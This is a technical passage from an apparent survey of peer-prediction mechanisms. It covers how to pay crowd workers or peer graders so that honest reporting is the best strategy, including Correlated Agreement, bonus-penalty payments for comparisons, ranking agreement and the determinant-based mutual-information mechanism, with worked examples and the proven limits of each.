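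When signals are categorical, honest workers' reports match on every positive entry and on no negative one. No other set of entries has a larger sum, so no joint strategy pays more than honesty.

To earn as much as honest workers, two workers must also match on every positive entry, so they must give the same report whenever they receive the same signal. They must avoid matching on any negative entry, so they can't give the same report for two different signals. This leaves only strategies in which both workers relabel the answers in the same way, which are the ties that strong truthfulness allows. Randomizing doesn't help, because the expected payment from a random strategy is an average of the expected payments from deterministic ones.

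With two answers, signals are categorical whenever each worker's signal makes the other worker more likely to have the same signal. With more answers, the condition is stricter, but it holds if workers usually recognize the right category and, when they make a mistake, are equally likely to choose any of the wrong ones. A question such as whether the animal in a photograph swims, flies or walks may come close to this.

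### Neighbouring grades

Grades are usually not categorical. If Mira thinks an essay deserves a 1 out of 4, Tom is more likely than usual to give it a 1, but also more likely to give it a 2. Suppose Mira and Tom each give every grade a quarter of the time, and their grades for the same essay have the following probabilities.

| | Tom: 1 | Tom: 2 | Tom: 3 | Tom: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira: 1 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
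| Mira: 2 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Mira: 3 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Mira: 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Two unrelated essays would receive any given pair of grades with probability 0.25² = 0.0625. Subtracting this from each entry gives the Delta matrix, whose entries are positive where the two grades are equal or adjacent.

If Mira and Tom are honest, each expects 0.17 under the matching rule. If they agree to report 1 for every essay they consider a 1 or a 2, and 4 for every other essay, each expects 0.20. Merging neighbouring grades lets them also match on essays that one of them considers a 1 and the other a 2. Neither would gain by being the only one to return to honest grading, so this is also an equilibrium. The requester can no longer tell bad essays from below-average ones.

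The same happens whenever the Delta matrix is symmetric and the signals are not categorical. Shnayder and colleagues prove this by taking two different signals whose entry in the matrix is positive and having both workers report them as one. The workers then earn what they would by reporting honestly, plus twice that entry. Such a pair always exists, because if a diagonal entry is not positive, another entry in its row must be, unless the whole row is zero and the signal gives no information about the peer's.

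They also checked how common this problem is, using data from a large provider of online courses whose students graded one another's work on fixed scales. One writing assignment, for example, asked whether the style was "not much of a style at all", "communicative", or "strong, flowing". The data covered 104 questions from 17 courses, each with more than 100 submissions, and 325,523 assessments. Each question offered up to five grades, most often three.

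About a third of the questions with three grades were categorical, and none of those with four or five were. On the longer scales, the average Delta matrix had a band of positive entries around the diagonal, so a 2 out of 5 from one student, for instance, made a 3 out of 5 from another more likely. The estimates use the grades that students reported, which may differ from what they thought, but students would have had to misreport in a very particular way to produce that band. Simple matching is therefore the wrong rule for graded work on longer scales.

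### Correlated Agreement

Shnayder and colleagues propose solving this by changing what counts as a match. Their Correlated Agreement mechanism uses the same bonus and penalty images, but two reports match whenever their entry in the Delta matrix is positive. In the essay example, a 2 matches a 1, a 2 or a 3. The requester needs to know which entries are positive, but not how large they are.

This mechanism is informed-truthful for any distribution of signals in which the workers' signals are related. A strategy is informed if the worker's reports depend in some way on her signal, and uninformed if they do not. Like strong truthfulness, informed truthfulness requires that no pair of workers can earn more than they would if both were honest, but it allows them to earn the same amount if both use informed strategies. Two honest workers therefore earn strictly more than any pair in which at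 least one strategy is uninformed.

Honest reports count as a match on every positive entry of the Delta matrix and on no negative one. Each pair of reports either counts as a match or does not, so no strategies can produce a larger sum of entries.

For the second step, suppose that Mira always gives the same report. Whether it matches Tom's then depends only on his signal, so the column for each of his signals counts either in full or not at all. Every column adds up to zero, so she earns 0. The honest payment is the sum of the positive entries, so it is positive.

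In the essay example, honest graders expect 0.215, and graders who merge neighbouring grades expect 0.20. A grader who always reports 2 earns nothing on average. A 2 matches three of the four grades, but it matches 75% of Tom's honest grades for both the bonus essay and the penalty essay. If Mira thinks an essay deserves a 2, she expects 0.13 from reporting a 2 and 0.10 from reporting a 1.

Mira and Tom do not need to be equally accurate, as long as every pair of workers has the same pattern of positive and negative entries. The workers do not need to know the probabilities, only to believe that the requester has the pattern right.

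### Labels that mean nearly the same thing

Correlated Agreement does not always give workers a reason to report exactly what they saw. Suppose workers label photographs as "ape", "monkey" or "leopard", and often confuse apes with monkeys.

| | Tom: ape | Tom: monkey | Tom: leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira: ape | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Mira: monkey | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Mira: leopard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

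Each worker sees an ape with probability 0.30 and a monkey with probability 0.30. The entries of the Delta matrix are therefore 0.06 for two apes or two monkeys, 0.04 for an ape and a monkey, −0.10 for a leopard with either an ape or a monkey, and 0.20 for two leopards. "Ape" and "monkey" have the same pattern of signs, so the mechanism scores the two reports identically. Honest workers have an expected payment of 0.40, and so do workers who call every monkey an ape.

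Shnayder and colleagues call such signals clustered. If no entry of the Delta matrix is zero, clustering is what allows workers to merge signals without losing money. A rarer exception to strong truthfulness occurs when Mira and Tom can relabel their answers in different ways and still reproduce the same pattern of signs. If we ignore that exception, Correlated Agreement is strongly truthful for about half of the 104 course questions. It is also strongly truthful for the four-grade essay example, because no two grades have the same pattern of signs.

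Such ties are a weakness, but a smaller one than that of flat pay, because honest workers still earn more than those who do not look. Once Mira has studied the photograph, calling a monkey an ape saves her no effort and earns her nothing extra. But a requester who needs the distinction has to rely on workers' willingness to make it for no extra pay.

Shnayder and colleagues prove that, for the photographs above, no set of scores makes the mechanism strongly truthful, even if the requester knows all the probabilities. This includes scores that give partial credit, such as 1 for two matching labels and 0.5 for an ape and a monkey. Let M be the total score for the two matching pairs, ape–ape and monkey–monkey, and let X be the total score for the two mixed pairs, ape–monkey and monkey–ape.

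- Mira must not gain by swapping "ape" and "monkey" while Tom is honest. Since two workers are more likely to see the same primate than different ones, this requires M to be greater than X.
- Mira and Tom must not gain by both calling every primate an ape, or by both calling every primate a monkey. If honesty pays more than each of these plans, it also pays more than their average. The difference between honesty and that average is 0.04 × (X − M), so X must be greater than M.

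These requirements contradict each other. If the requester pays enough for mixed pairs to prevent merging, a worker gains by swapping the labels instead.

The theorem covers rules that apply the same scores to the bonus pair and the penalty pair. Schoenebeck and Yu avoid it by scoring the two differently. Let R be the probability of a pair of signals from one image divided by its probability from two unrelated images. In one version of their mechanism, the payment is

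1 + ln R(bonus pair) − R(penalty pair).

If workers are honest, the average payment is the mutual information between their signals. In the photograph example this is 0.397, compared with 0.395 if both workers call every monkey an ape. Distinguishing monkeys from apes therefore raises the average payment by only about 0.002, and a worker who finds this even slightly tiring would not do it. The mechanism also works when answers are continuous, such as drivers' reports of their commuting times. If the requester has to estimate R from the reports, the guarantee is approximate, and the ties include cases where the two workers relabel their answers differently.

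### Learning the pattern from the reports

Correlated Agreement requires the requester to know which entries of the Delta matrix are positive. She may be able to guess this for essay grades, but probably not for a thousand similar image labels. Shnayder and colleagues therefore give a detail-free version, in which she estimates the signs from the workers' reports.

1. Mira and Tom both label the same large set of images.
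2. The requester splits the images at random into two halves.
3. She estimates a Delta matrix from the reports in each half.
4. She scores the first half with the signs from the second, and the second half with the signs from the first.

Because of the split, Mira's report about an image cannot change the scores that apply to that image. She and Tom could still try to distort the estimates by misreporting everywhere. They would gain nothing if the estimates were exact, because honest reports scored with the true signs already collect every positive entry, and no other combination of strategies and match rules can collect more.

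With a limited number of images, some of the estimated signs will be wrong. The requester chooses a tolerance ε and a probability of failure δ. Shnayder and colleagues prove that, for n possible answers, a number of images proportional to

n³ log(1/δ)/ε²

is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, no strategies then earn more than ε above honesty, and all uninformed strategies earn strictly less. Halving ε requires four times as many images by this bound, and going from two answers to five requires about sixteen times as many. The result doesn't give the constant of proportionality, so it shows how the requirement grows but not whether a particular job is large enough.

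The signs that are hardest to estimate belong to entries close to zero, where a wrong sign reduces honest workers' payment very little. In the essay example, if the requester wrongly decided that grades 1 and 2 do not match, the honest payment would fall only from 0.215 to 0.20. The larger practical limit is that two workers have to label every image in the set.

### Comparing two items

Many requesters ask workers which of two items is better, because people often find this easier than giving a grade. Developers of language models, for example, train them on people's comparisons of two replies. The rules above require tasks that are unrelated and alike, so they do not cover comparisons, which can be related. If Mira prefers item A to item B and B to C, she probably prefers A to C as well.

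Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, make use of these connections. Suppose Mira compares A with B, Tom compares C with B, and Ines compares C with A. Each reports whether the first item of the pair is better. If Mira prefers A to B, A is probably one of the better items and B one of the worse ones. She should therefore expect C to beat B more often than it beats A, which makes Tom's answer more likely than Ines's to match her own. Her payment, which they call the bonus-penalty payment, is

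- 2 if her answer matches Tom's but not Ines's
- −2 if it matches Ines's but not Tom's
- 0 if it matches both or neither

Suppose all six possible rankings of the three items are equally likely. Workers order two neighbouring items correctly with probability 0.7, and the best and worst items with probability 0.9. If A looks better than B to Mira, she expects Tom to prefer C to B with probability 0.58 and Ines to prefer C to A with probability 0.42. On average, she earns 0.32 by telling the truth and loses 0.32 by lying. If all three always say that the first item is better, each earns 0.

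The payment also rewards consistency. Mira earns −2 exactly when the three answers form a cycle, as when she prefers A to B, Tom prefers B to C and Ines prefers C to A. Answering honestly gives the three answers the best chance of fitting into a single ranking.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium if the items look alike in advance and the comparisons satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this type of transitivity, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C more often than A beats B or B beats C. No equilibrium in which all workers use the same strategy pays more than honesty, and the only one that pays as much is the one in which they all swap their answers. Equilibria in which workers use different strategies may pay more, but strangers would find these hard to arrange.

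The proof uses only the fact that, whatever Mira sees, Tom's signal is more likely than Ines's to match it, a property called uniform dominance. The bonus-penalty payment is the only one that makes honesty strictly best in every case with this property, except that the requester can change its scale and add amounts that Mira cannot influence.

Each worker makes only one comparison, so the method suits workers who stay only briefly. But the requester has to collect comparisons in triangles. If she starts with a list of pairs she cares about, completing the triangles may take up to six times as many comparisons.

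Chen and colleagues tested whether real preferences have the right structure, using 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They calculated what each person would have earned, averaged over 100 random draws of items and peers. More than three quarters would have earned a positive amount with their actual rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Replacing one person's answers with random ones, while the others kept theirs, also lowered the payments. Nobody was being paid by the rule, so the test concerns how people's tastes are related, not whether the payment would have changed their behaviour. The researchers had also restricted the group by age, sex, region and time taken, to avoid serious violations of transitivity.

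Tastes that divide people into groups are harder to handle. If some customers want the newest telephone and others want the cheapest, a customer who wants the newest may be scored against two who want the cheapest. Their answers are likely to contradict hers, so she may gain by misreporting her own.

### Ranking many items

A worker who reads five essays can give more than one comparison. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple rule for paying her for a whole ranking. She earns 1 for each pair of items that she and a peer put in the same order, and loses 1 for each pair they put in opposite orders. If Mira ranks three essays A, B, C and Tom ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each earns 1. The number of pairs in opposite orders is called the Kendall tau distance between the rankings.

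This rule pays for plain agreement, with no penalty images. Under output agreement, the same kind of payment led Mira to hide an unusual answer because "yes" was common from the start. In a ranking, if the items look alike in advance, both orders of A and B are equally likely before anyone reads them. So once Mira thinks A is better, Tom is more likely to agree than disagree, however surprising her opinion is.

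The proof assumes that the items are interchangeable in advance, that workers' errors do not favour particular items, and that a worker is more likely to perceive two items in their true order than in reverse. Several standard statistical models of ranking satisfy these conditions. The proof allows workers to differ in accuracy.

Workers may know more than they report, as when Mira has a detailed numerical impression of each essay. This extra detail causes trouble when she must choose between "good" and "bad", but a ranking has no fixed dividing line, so honesty remains best. Honesty is also best if the requester asks only for the top few items. If workers must pick the best three of ten, the score is ten times the number of shared choices, minus nine, which averages zero for someone who picks at random.

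If the others are honest, Mira's honest ranking maximizes her average score. It also gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any target score as any other ranking does, and a better chance for some targets. She should therefore be honest even if she is paid only for scores above a certain level. To prove this, Chen and colleagues start from a false ranking and repeatedly swap two neighbouring items that are in the wrong order until they reach the honest ranking. Each swap changes only one comparison and either improves her chances or leaves them unchanged.

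This guarantee can fail when workers rank different sets of items. Suppose Mira believes the order of three essays is A, B, C, and three peers each compare one pair. The peers who compare A with B and A with C are accurate, while the third nearly guesses. If Mira reports her true ranking, both accurate peers contradict her whenever A is the worst essay. If she reports B, A, C instead, they both contradict her only when the true order is C, A, B, so the false ranking is less likely to get the lowest possible score. The requester can restore the guarantee by scoring Mira against one randomly chosen peer instead of adding up her scores against all three.

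Under this rule, workers can still earn the maximum by agreeing in advance to rank the essays in the order in which they appear on the screen. Chen and colleagues suggest showing the items to each worker in a different random order and without common labels. Honesty then pays more than any other strategy that uses no information about the items except their quality, apart from reversing the whole ranking, which pays the same. Shuffling doesn't help if workers can sort the items by something else they can all see, such as the author's institution.

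In simulations with 25 workers and 30 items, honest rankings earned more than random ones at every level of the payment distribution, as the theory predicts. Real sushi rankings did not follow this pattern perfectly, but they still earned high scores more often than random rankings did. Scrambling one person's sushi ranking step by step steadily lowered that person's average payment.

They also measured how quickly a worker's expected payment falls as her judgement becomes noisier, relative to how much the payment varies by luck. As the number of items grew, the ranking rule did better on this measure than the other rules they tested, including the bonus-penalty payment, partly because it has more information about each worker. But it needs at least two workers to have ranked both items in each pair, whereas the bonus-penalty payment can score a comparison that only one worker has made.

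## Making truth-telling dominant again: the determinant mechanism

Rules that pay for agreement beyond chance make honesty Mira's best response when Tom is honest, but honesty can lose her money if he swaps "yes" and "no". Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck proposed a payment rule under which honesty would be her best response in both cases.

### Paying for mutual information

They suggested paying each worker the mutual information between her reports and a peer's, which is zero if the two are unrelated. By the data-processing inequality, Mira cannot increase it by altering her answers, whatever Tom does with his. If Tom swaps all his answers, her honest answers reveal as much about his as before. If he guesses half the time, they reveal less, but lying would not raise her payment.

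The requester does not know the probabilities needed to calculate the mutual information. She has only the workers' answers to a limited number of tasks, so she needs a payment that is an unbiased estimator of the mutual information, meaning that it equals the mutual information on average, for any crowd. If the average were slightly off, a worker might gain a little by lying.

Shannon's (1948) mutual information has no unbiased estimator. This follows from a result in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a payment depends on k independent tasks. Its average is the sum, over every possible list of answer pairs, of the payment for that list times the list's probability. Each list's probability is the product of k entries from the table of answer-pair probabilities, so the average is a polynomial of degree at most k in those entries, whereas Shannon's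 mutual information is not a polynomial in them.

Shannon's measure contains logarithms, and no polynomial equals it. If Mira and Tom always agree and both see "yes" with probability p, for instance, the measure is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

As p approaches 0, the slope of this curve grows without limit, which a polynomial's slope cannot do. Mechanisms based on Shannon's measure could therefore be exactly truthful only with infinitely many tasks. Kong solved this problem by finding a polynomial measure.

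### The mechanism step by step

The new measure uses the determinant, a number calculated from a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc. If the table holds the probabilities of two workers' answer pairs, the determinant is zero exactly when their answers are independent. In the running example, it is 0.40 × 0.30 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0975. For larger tables, the determinant is zero whenever one row is a linear combination of the others.

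If each task has C possible answers, the mechanism has four steps.

1. The requester gives Mira and Tom the same tasks, at least 2C of them, each in a separate random order.
2. She divides the tasks into two sets of at least C tasks.
3. For each set, she makes a table that counts how often each pair of answers occurred.
4. She calculates the determinant of each table and pays each worker the product of the two determinants.

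If there are more than two workers, each receives the sum of these products over all her peers.

Suppose the tasks are four images, with A and B in one set and C and D in the other. If both workers say "yes" to A and C and "no" to B and D, both determinants are 1 and each worker earns 1. If Tom instead says "no" to C and "yes" to D, the determinant for the second set is −1 and each worker loses 1. If either worker gives the same answer to both images in a set, both workers earn 0.

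The requester needs two sets of questions because a single determinant tends to be negative for workers who usually disagree. In an example with 11 questions, Kong describes two workers with opposite tastes whose determinants on the two sets are −6 and −4, so each earns the product, 24. Squaring one determinant would also give a positive number, but then workers with unrelated answers would earn money by luck. With separate sets, their lucky and unlucky answers cancel out on average.

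In the running example with four images, the average determinant for each set is 2 × 0.0975 = 0.195 if both workers are honest. The sets are independent, so the average payment is 0.195² = 0.038. The average payment grows quickly with the number of images and would be 77 with 20 images. Kong therefore divides the payments by a number that depends only on the size of the job, which does not affect the workers' incentives.

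### Why altering the answers never pays

Kong calls a mechanism dominantly truthful if it meets two conditions.

- Truth-telling maximizes a worker's expected payment whatever strategies the others use.
- If she believes that at least one informative peer is truthful, truth-telling pays her strictly more than any strategy that is not a permutation strategy.

A peer is informative if the joint probability table of the two workers' signals has a nonzero determinant. When there are two possible answers, every peer whose signals are statistically dependent on the worker's is informative. Flat pay meets the condition that truth-telling maximizes payment, but not the condition that it earns strictly higher pay.

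The guarantee covers consistent strategies, which treat every task in the same way and ignore the other tasks. Mira can describe such a strategy with a table that has a row for each signal and a column for each report. If she flips one answer in five at random, the rows are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, 0.8. Write S for this table, U for the table of signal probabilities and Q for the table of Tom's strategy. Multiplying the three as matrices gives the probabilities of the reported pairs. The determinant of a product of matrices is the product of their determinants, so

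det(reports) = det(S) × det(U) × det(Q).

The expected payment is proportional to the square of this number. Mira controls only det(S). With two answers, det(S) is her probability of saying "yes" after seeing "yes" minus her probability of saying "yes" after seeing "no". So it lies between −1 and 1, and its square is 1 only if she is always honest or always swaps her answers. Any other strategy reduces her expected payment, unless the rest of the product is zero.

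The argument also works with more answers. A strategy that gives a fixed report for each signal has a determinant of 1 or −1 if every signal gets a different report, and 0 if two signals get the same one. The determinant of a randomized strategy is a weighted average of these numbers, so it lies between −1 and 1.

Mira's expected payments for four images are as follows.

| Mira's strategy | Tom is honest | Tom swaps "yes" and "no" | Tom flips one answer in five | Tom always says "yes" |
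|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Swaps "yes" and "no" | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Flips one answer in five | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every column, honesty pays her at least as much as any other strategy. Flipping one answer in five multiplies her payment by 0.6² = 0.36. If Tom always gives the same answer, she earns 0 whatever she does. No pair of strategies in the table pays more than honesty by both, and Kong proves that the mechanism is informed-truthful as well as dominantly truthful. Informed truthfulness does not follow from dominant truthfulness, because a mechanism can make honesty dominant and still pay more for some other joint behaviour.

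Workers do not need to know or agree on the signal probabilities, as long as they believe the tasks are alike before seeing them. The requester does not need to know the probabilities either, so the mechanism is detail-free.

The squared determinant also discourages partial effort. If Mira looks at 60% of the images and tosses a coin for the rest, she flips one answer in five on average, so she saves 40% of the effort but loses 64% of the pay. If looking at every image is worth the effort, looking at only some of them leaves her worse off. But Tom's carelessness lowers her pay in the same way, and she may stop looking if she expects him to guess often.

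Kong also uses the payments to rank workers. Suppose each task has an unknown correct answer and the workers' errors are independent. If at least three workers give useful answers, the differences between their average payments are proportional to the differences in how well their answers track the correct ones. With enough essays, a teacher could then find the best graders without grading the essays herself.

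### Three or more answers

When workers can easily confuse an ape with a monkey, Correlated Agreement pays them as much for calling every monkey an ape as for telling the two apart. The determinant mechanism pays them nothing on average for merging the two labels, because merging makes the determinant zero.

But the payment for telling them apart is very small. In the photograph example, the determinant of the signal table is 0.002, and honest workers earn about 0.00014 on average for six photographs. With the four essay grades in the earlier example, honest graders earn only about 0.00000002 on average for eight essays, although any single payment is −1, 0 or 1. To pay them 0.17 on average, as simple matching does, the requester would have to multiply every payment by more than seven million. A lucky grader would then earn over seven million, and an unlucky one would owe as much. More essays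 would reduce the role of luck, but the mechanism is best suited to questions with two answers.

### Plans that span several tasks

Workers often see several tasks before they answer any of them. A student with ten essays to grade may avoid failing all ten, and people who take multiple-choice tests dislike giving the same letter many times in a row. The proof does not cover such behaviour because it is not a consistent strategy. *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) shows that a worker can profit from planning across tasks under Correlated Agreement, even if everyone else is truthful.

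The determinant mechanism does better on this point. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, proves that if Mira's peers use consistent strategies, honesty maximizes her expected payment among all plans, including those that depend on everything she has seen. So it is still an equilibrium for everyone to be honest.

The proof is simple for four images and two answers. If the two images in a set look the same to Mira, Tom is as likely to answer "yes" then "no" as "no" then "yes", so the set's determinant averages zero whatever she reports. The determinant is also zero if she gives both images the same answer. She can therefore affect her expected payment only if she saw one violent and one harmless image in each set. In that case, she can get a nonzero determinant in a set only by reporting what she saw or by swapping the two answers.

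In the running example, an honest Tom says "yes" with probability 0.73 if Mira saw "yes" and 0.33 if she saw "no". Her expected determinant for a set is the difference, about 0.39, if she reports what she saw, and −0.39 if she reverses it. Being honest in both sets earns her the square of that difference, about 0.155. Reversing both earns the same, reversing only one earns −0.155, and no plan earns more than honesty.

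However, Mira often expects to earn no more by being honest than by lying. Unless she saw exactly two violent and two harmless images, at least one set contains two images that look the same to her, and her expected payment is 0 whatever she reports. This happens about 63% of the time in the running example. If her first three images all look violent, she has no financial reason to look at the fourth. Using more images makes this less common.

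The dominance guarantee fails if Tom can plan across tasks too. In Frongillo's example, Mira and Tom always see the same thing and half of all images are violent. Tom ignores the images and answers "yes, no, yes, no". If Mira is honest, her answers are unrelated to his and she earns 0 on average. If she follows the same pattern, she earns 1 every time. Two workers who both follow the pattern earn 1 each, while two honest workers earn 1/4 on average, so informed truthfulness fails as well.

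Some failure of this kind is unavoidable if a peer can follow any script, meaning any fixed set of reports, because only flat pay makes honesty a best response to all of them. The determinant mechanism avoids the problem by assuming that peers use consistent strategies. If Tom must treat all images alike, he can follow only two scripts, "yes" to everything and "no" to everything. Against either one, the mechanism pays Mira a flat 0 whatever she reports, so honesty is still a best response.

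### Do random task orders block the script?

Kong considers the consistency assumption reasonable if each worker receives the tasks in an independent random order. Random ordering does prevent workers from coordinating their answers by task position. Suppose Mira and Tom both answer "yes, no, yes, no" in the order in which the images appear on their own screens. Their "yes" answers then fall on unrelated pairs of images, and each worker earns 0 on average. If Tom does this, Mira earns 0 on average whatever her strategy, so honesty is as good as any other.

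Random orders do not help if the workers can recognize the tasks. Students who grade the same four essays can agree on which two to praise, whatever order they read them in. The requester can make this less profitable by waiting for the answers before she divides the essays into sets at random. The students then earn 1 only if one praised essay falls in each set, which happens two times in three. Their average payment drops from 1 to 0.67, which is still more than honest students earn, since their average is at most 0.25.

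Random orders also do not rule out planning that ignores the order. Suppose that whenever Tom sees two violent and two harmless images, he says "yes" to one violent and one harmless image, each chosen at random, and that he is honest otherwise. In the running example, an honest Mira then loses 0.019 on average, while she would earn 0 by always saying "yes". Tom has no reason to do this, because he loses the same amount, but a dominant strategy has to be best even against a peer who acts against his own interest. Honesty is therefore not dominant with random orders, although it is safe against scripts based on position.

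Under Zhang and Schoenebeck's Matching Agreement mechanism, no joint plan pays workers more than honesty, even if every worker plans across tasks. The requester shuffles the tasks for each worker and picks one that Mira and Tom both did and one that only Tom did. She rewards Mira if Mira's answer to the shared task fits Tom's answer to it better than it fits his answer to the other task. To judge the fit, she must either know how the workers' signals are related or estimate this from many tasks, which makes the guarantee only approximate. The proof also assumes that workers can tell tasks apart only by their signals, so it does not cover students who recognize an essay.

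### How few tasks can work

Aznag and colleagues asked whether any other measure could replace the determinant. They considered measures that are zero for unrelated answers and that neither worker can raise by altering her own answers. They proved that with three tasks or fewer, the only such measure with an unbiased estimator is the one that is always zero. With two possible answers and four or five tasks, the only ones are constant multiples of the squared determinant.

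When there are two possible answers, the workers' answers are unrelated exactly when the determinant is zero. A polynomial measure that is zero in all those cases must have the determinant as a factor. The measure also cannot be negative, since a worker could then raise it to zero by ignoring her signal. The remaining factor must therefore be zero wherever the determinant is, because otherwise the measure would change sign as the determinant passed through zero. This makes the square of the determinant a factor of the measure. The square has degree 4, so the requester needs at least four tasks.

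With six tasks there are alternatives, including one from Aznag and colleagues that multiplies the squared determinant by a number that increases as the answers become more one-sided. This could be useful when violent images are very common. In the earlier example where each worker sees "yes" 88% of the time, the squared determinant is about 14 times smaller than in the running example, and the alternative measure is roughly twice the squared determinant.

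*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends these results to any number of answers and formalizes the main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If both workers choose from the same C answers, the requester needs at least 2C tasks, so Kong's original mechanism uses the minimum. With more tasks, every measure that works is still the squared determinant multiplied by another polynomial.

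All such measures therefore share a weakness of the determinant. In an example from Kong, workers can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and their answer pairs have these probabilities.

| | Tom: yes | Tom: no | Tom: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira: yes | 3/18 | 1/18 | 2/18 |
| Mira: no | 1/18 | 3/18 | 2/18 |
| Mira: unsure | 2/18 | 2/18 | 2/18 |

The workers' answers are related, since when Mira answers "yes", Tom is three times as likely to answer "yes" as "no". But the "unsure" row is the average of the other two rows, so the determinant is zero. Honest workers earn nothing on average under any exact rule that uses a fixed number of tasks.

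The limits are even stricter if the workers have different sets of answers, for example if Mira gives one to three stars and Tom gives a thumbs up or down. Kong proves that Mira's expected payment must then be zero. The main step shows that the measure is zero whenever there is an answer Mira never gives. If she always gives one star when Tom's thumb is down and two when it is up, she never gives three, so the measure is zero even though her answers reveal his exactly. She could produce any other relation between her stars and Tom's thumbs by altering these answers at random. Since altering answers cannot raise the measure, it must be zero for every relation.

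These results apply only to rules that must be exactly right for every possible crowd, so they do not rule out approximate guarantees, or rules such as Correlated Agreement when the requester knows how the signals are related.

Another way to save tasks is to guard against fewer kinds of lie. Kong gives a rule that needs only four tasks for any number of answers, even if the workers' sets of answers differ. Its average payment is the sum of the squared entries of the Delta matrix. Under this rule, Mira cannot gain by relabelling her answers, ignoring her signals or mixing the two, but she may gain by merging answers. With the four essay grades, if Tom is honest, she expects about 0.018 from honest grading and 0.025 from reporting 1 for every essay she considers a 1 or a 2, and 4 for all the others.

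### Measuring information by volume

Kong generalized the determinant measure before these limits were known. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2022) introduces volume mutual information, which measures how informative Mira's answers are by how many less informative sets of answers exist.

The tables of answer pairs that Mira could produce by altering her honest answers fill a region, and the measure is the volume of that region. If she alters her answers, the tables she could produce by altering them again fill a new region. This region lies inside the original one, because she could already have produced each of its tables from her honest answers, so its volume cannot be larger.

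A designer can also weight some parts of the region more heavily than others, and each choice of weights gives a different measure. The determinant measure belongs to this family. Kong shows that the determinant measure may not be the best for encouraging effort, and constructs other members of the family that come close to the best for a particular effort goal.

### How much the payments vary

In the running example, two workers who are honest on four images earn 1 about 6% of the time, lose 1 about 2% of the time and earn 0 otherwise. Part of this variation comes from the requester's arbitrary division of the images into two sets, since a different division can change the payment for the same answers.

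Aznag and colleagues remove this source of luck by averaging over all possible divisions. They prove that the result has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator that uses the same fixed number of tasks. They also scale the payments so that the highest possible average is 1. For four images and two answers, the rule is short enough to state in full.

| Answer pairs for the four images | Payment |
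|---|---|
| Both "yes" twice and both "no" twice | 8/3 |
| Two disagreements in each direction | 8/3 |
| Each of the four possible pairs once | −4/3 |
| Anything else | 0 |

On this scale, honest workers in the running example earn 0.152 on average, however many images they label, but the standard deviation of their payments depends heavily on the number of images.

| Number of images | Average payment | Standard deviation |
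|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.152 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.152 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.152 | 0.07 |

With Kong's original division into two sets, the standard deviation for four images is 1.13 on the same scale. Averaging over the divisions reduces the typical error, but it is still more than five times the average payment, and even with 20 images it is larger than the average payment. Four tasks are therefore enough to make honesty best on average, but too few to pay a particular worker reliably for her honesty.

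The requester can save some work by stopping as soon as the answers so far determine the payment. For example, if the first three images all produce the same pair of answers, the payment is 0 whatever happens with the fourth. Stopping early this way, she needs at most 3.75 images on average. She can use the saving to run a five-image version of the rule some of the time, which makes the payments vary less while keeping the average at four images or fewer.

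If she does not fix the number of tasks in advance, she can also use measures that reward any relation between the answers. One rule from Aznag and colleagues gives Mira and Tom new tasks until Mira repeats her first answer. Mira earns 1 if Tom's answers to the first and last tasks are the same, and loses 1 if his answers to the first two tasks are the same. If her answers are informative, Tom should agree with himself more often on tasks that looked alike to her. In the running example, he does so with probability 0.58, compared with 0.505 for two arbitrary images, so she earns about 0.077 on average. The rule works for workers with different sets of possible answers. If Mira has C possible answers, it takes at most C + 1 tasks on average, but the number of tasks in a single run has no upper limit.

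A faster version needs only three tasks on average, whatever the number of answers. It usually stops after two tasks, but if the workers give the same pair of answers both times, it continues until Mira gives her first answer again and pays her more the longer this takes. She can then raise her pay as much as she likes by continuing to work and avoiding that answer.

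## Shared shortcuts and questions with known answers

The payment rules so far assume that a worker who looks at an image learns only one thing about it, her signal, and that this is what the requester wants. But workers can also see other features, such as an image's brightness or an essay's length. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) objected in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that workers can agree on such features without doing the work.

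### Agreeing on something cheap

Suppose half the images are dark and half are bright, and brightness has nothing to do with violence. Mira and Tom both say "yes" to every dark image and "no" to every bright one. Their answers always match on the same image, and match half the time on two different images. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule subtracts the second rate from the first, so each expects 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

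| Mira reports | Tom reports violence | Tom reports brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.195 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0 | 0.5 |

The penalty for matching on different images stops workers from profiting by always saying "yes", but it does not stop them from profiting by reporting brightness, because those answers vary from image to image and are correlated between workers. Both workers reporting brightness is an equilibrium, and it pays more than twice as much as honest reporting.

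The determinant mechanism has the same weakness. With four images, two honest workers earn 0.038 on average and two workers who report brightness earn 0.25. If Tom reports brightness, Mira earns nothing on average by being honest and 0.25 by also reporting brightness, so the mechanism's dominance guarantee fails too.

Gao and colleagues prove that no detail-free mechanism can solve this if it works for any group of three or more workers and uses only their reports. Suppose that careful judgements of violence and quick judgements of brightness follow the same probabilities. The requester then cannot tell the two sets of reports apart and must pay the same for both, so workers who report brightness save effort. Every such mechanism therefore has some situation in which all the workers prefer the shortcut.

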